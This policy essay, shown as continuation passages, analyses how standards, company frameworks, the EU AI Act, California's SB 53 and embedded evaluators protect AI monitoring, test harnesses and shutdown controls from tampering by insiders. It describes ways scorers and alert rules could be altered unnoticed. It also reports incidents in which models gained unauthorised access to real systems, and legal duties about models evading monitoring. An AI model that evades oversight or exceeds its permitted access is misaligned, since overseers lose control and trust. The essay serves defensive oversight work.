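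### A draft standard for the highest level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, completed a first draft of a standard for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. It is designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. That assumption is not absurd, because Microsoft's engineers guessed that at least 1,000 people had worked on the SolarWinds operation.

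The draft covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, which makes it more useful for oversight tools than either RAND report. The critical assets it lists are the most capable models, the research and software that could help a rival build similar ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. The list doesn't name monitoring systems, evaluation harnesses or shutdown controls.

How much protection a tool gets depends largely on where it runs. The draft puts the weights in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and engineers may not write code interactively. One engineer would therefore find it hard to alter a monitoring program there unnoticed. Software that doesn't need direct access to the weights runs on a wider network with looser rules, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments using code that people have not fully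 reviewed. A harness only has to send questions and receive answers, so it would probably run on the wider network. A developer could put the scorer and stored results in their own enclave-style environment.

Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to authorise certain actions, but each company decides which ones, "with emphasis on operations involving covered models" and the keys that protect them. A company could easily add changes to alert rules and scoring instructions to its list. The US government control behind this requirement calls for organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. That risk is a good reason to let one person stop a model.

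The draft sorts all staff into five levels by their access to the models and to security-critical infrastructure. People at the higher levels must report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs and give notice of travel, and the company interviews their references. The maintainer of a harness could be placed near the bottom unless the company counts the harness as security-critical.

The draft requires connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Bybit's approvers lacked this independence because they all relied on Safe's website. The same reasoning supports using two monitoring systems from separate teams, but the draft applies the rule only to encryption devices.

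The task force doubts that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out people recruited by a state. It treats misaligned AI models as a form of insider threat but leaves measures specific to them to later versions of the draft. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its facilities, and the task force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit their employers to anything.

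### What the companies promise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that some developers commit to protecting their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also states that no publicly confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025.

Anthropic's main policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions tied security requirements to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that ASL-3 security measures aim to stop people from illicitly obtaining model weights.

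In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed that standard. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for or under pressure from a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An engineer with Sharp's skills and access might well fall into the first group. The exclusion was honest, since few companies could stop such a person, but it left out some of the people best placed to alter an oversight tool. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2025 wording may not reflect its current commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

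Those reports deal with oversight tools more directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's internal monitoring, tests of that monitoring, and reviews of code changes. But it covers them as part of assessing misaligned models, and a compromised engineer could weaken the same tools without a model's help.

Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July illustrate the difference between protecting model weights and protecting tests. Its models, running without their usual cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment let them reach the internet. Stronger protection against weight theft wouldn't necessarily have corrected that misconfiguration. Anthropic later attributed these incidents and a separate one during UK government testing partly to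 "a failure of operational security".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. The security measures include access controls, secure development, software supply chain protection and independent audits, which would have some value for oversight tools too. The framework treats a model's ability to undermine its safeguards as a subject for research, but it has no comparable category for engineers who undermine them.

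Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends roughly level 2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. It describes these measures as protection against weight theft. It therefore has the same gap as RAND's framework, and a model could have level 4 protection while its test results had much less.

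### European law and the stop function

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they meet the law.

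The Code's security commitment addresses unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights or who manage access to them. They must also reduce the risk of sabotage, for example by checking training data for tampering. The background checks might not cover an engineer who can edit a scorer but can't reach the weights.

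Another part of the Code comes closer to protecting harnesses because it requires rigorous evaluations with reproducible results. Repeating an evaluation would expose a scorer that someone had altered for a single run. But if the alteration is permanent, a second run with the same scorer will reproduce the wrong result, so the person repeating the evaluation needs a separately written scorer or some hand-graded answers.

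Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article doesn't specify who may alter the stop function, how often anyone must test it, or how to prevent a wrongful stop. An AI developer's internal use of a coding agent also doesn't by itself bring that agent under the article.

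Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. That wording fits an intruder with a stolen token better than an employee with legitimate access. The Act also requires providers to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would have reached back to the start of every break-in compared earlier except the one at SolarWinds. But the logging rules don't require a separate copy or an outside witness, so an administrator might be able to edit the entries.

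The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This provision explicitly covers insiders and tampering, but only for weights.

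Elsewhere, the law requires the framework to explain how the company manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight mechanisms. The company must also report certain incidents in which a model deceives the company to subvert its controls or monitoring. That reporting duty doesn't apply when an engineer disables the same monitoring, though other duties may apply if serious harm follows.

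SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every change to its monitoring system, and then breaks that promise, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. However, the risk of a penalty gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who finds that a manager has altered a test result may have good reason to use that channel, because the people who run the ordinary logs may work under that manager.

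### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

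A company has to choose its auditor a month before the standards are due, which is awkward. But the standards could cover oversight tools by name. They could require each company to list everyone who can change its monitoring, testing, shutdown and logging software, and to identify anyone who can do so alone. An auditor could check the list against the systems' actual permissions in a few days, without seeing any model weights or research secrets.

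The documents differ in who checks compliance as well as in their legal force.

| Document | Binding? | Who checks | Does it cover engineers who alter oversight tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's two reports | No | The company | Only where a tool helps to protect weights or research secrets |
| Draft level 5 standard | No | The company's own security officer certifies its facilities | If the company adds the tools to its list |
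| Company frameworks | Partly, through SB 53 | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Mostly indirectly |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it helps to show compliance with a binding duty | The European Commission | Partly, through measures against insiders and sabotage |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Mainly national authorities | It requires a stop function but doesn't specify who may alter it |
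| SB 53 | Yes | California's attorney general | It covers insiders who alter weights, and models that evade oversight |
| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors | It depends on the standards due in January |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check whether the tools in use match the ones the company describes, which a written policy can't establish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

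An evaluator with this kind of access could compare the running monitoring system with a separate build, plant a sample that should raise an alert, read the list of people who can change the alert rules, and watch an unannounced shutdown drill. METR has already reviewed the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and in October 2026 it reported gaps.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR depends on the company's consent. Evaluators also need to inspect the underlying systems directly. If they read the alert rules on a dashboard that the monitoring team maintains, a compromised dashboard could mislead them, just as a compromised interface led Bybit's approvers to sign a malicious transaction.

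A handful of evaluators can check only some of a developer's changes to its oversight tools. If the developer makes 200 changes a week and the evaluators read 20 at random, they have a 10 percent chance of reading any particular harmful change. If an insider makes one harmful change a week for ten weeks, the evaluators have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of reading at least one, and they still have to recognise it as harmful. They would do better to read every change that loosens a rule or removes an alert, as long as someone outside the monitoring team decides which changes those are.

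The companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some redaction is reasonable, since a detailed account of a monitoring gap would help an attacker until the company closed it. But a reader can't tell whether a redacted passage would have changed the conclusion. The evaluators could state in each report whether the redactions affect their overall judgement, and the company could agree in advance not to redact that statement.

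### The costs of controlling insiders

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5, especially over measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company could limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

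Controls on oversight tools impose these burdens on far fewer people than controls on all AI research. If a developer's tools change 200 times a week and a second person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, the reviews take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. That is a small share of the staff's time at a company with thousands of employees. A 24-hour delay may be a greater burden than review, because it also holds up corrections to faulty alerts. The developer could let changes that only add an alert go live at once and delay those that remove one. The controls are still useful even if a state could defeat all of them. An unrevoked key was enough to start the LiteLLM attack, and stopping that didn't require level 5.

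Surveillance of staff is a harder problem. At level 3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to sensitive systems, and the draft level 5 standard adds intensive monitoring of those with the most access. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether such monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois and how to screen people from other countries fairly. Researchers who object to questions about their foreign friends may also leave for a company that doesn't ask them. Employees who expect managers to read every message may hesitate to report a manager's misconduct.

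Developers can reduce this problem by controlling actions before they investigate people. A two-person rule applies to everyone and doesn't require anyone to know about an engineer's debts or relatives. A tamper-evident log also protects innocent employees, such as the colleagues Sharp tried to frame. These measures are weaker against two employees who collude, so some vetting still makes sense for the few people who can approve changes to the most important tools.

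Colleagues often notice warning signs too. RAND cites a US defence study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. The study doesn't show how many innocent people behave the same way, so a colleague's report should lead to a careful review of the relevant changes rather than the employee's immediate dismissal.

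Secrecy can also hinder outside checks. At level 4, RAND recommends treating the details of weight security as sensitive, hiding some monitoring systems from most employees, and never letting third parties into the protected environment. These rules make sense as protection against spies, but a company could also use them to keep out an evaluator who might embarrass it. SB 53 partly addresses this problem for published frameworks. A company may redact them for security reasons, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

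An evaluator can sometimes check the tools without entering the protected environment. An employee reads out the running program's fingerprint, and the evaluator compares it with the fingerprint of a build made elsewhere. The evaluator then has to trust that the employee is reading from the right machine, though signed measurements from the machine's hardware could help confirm this.
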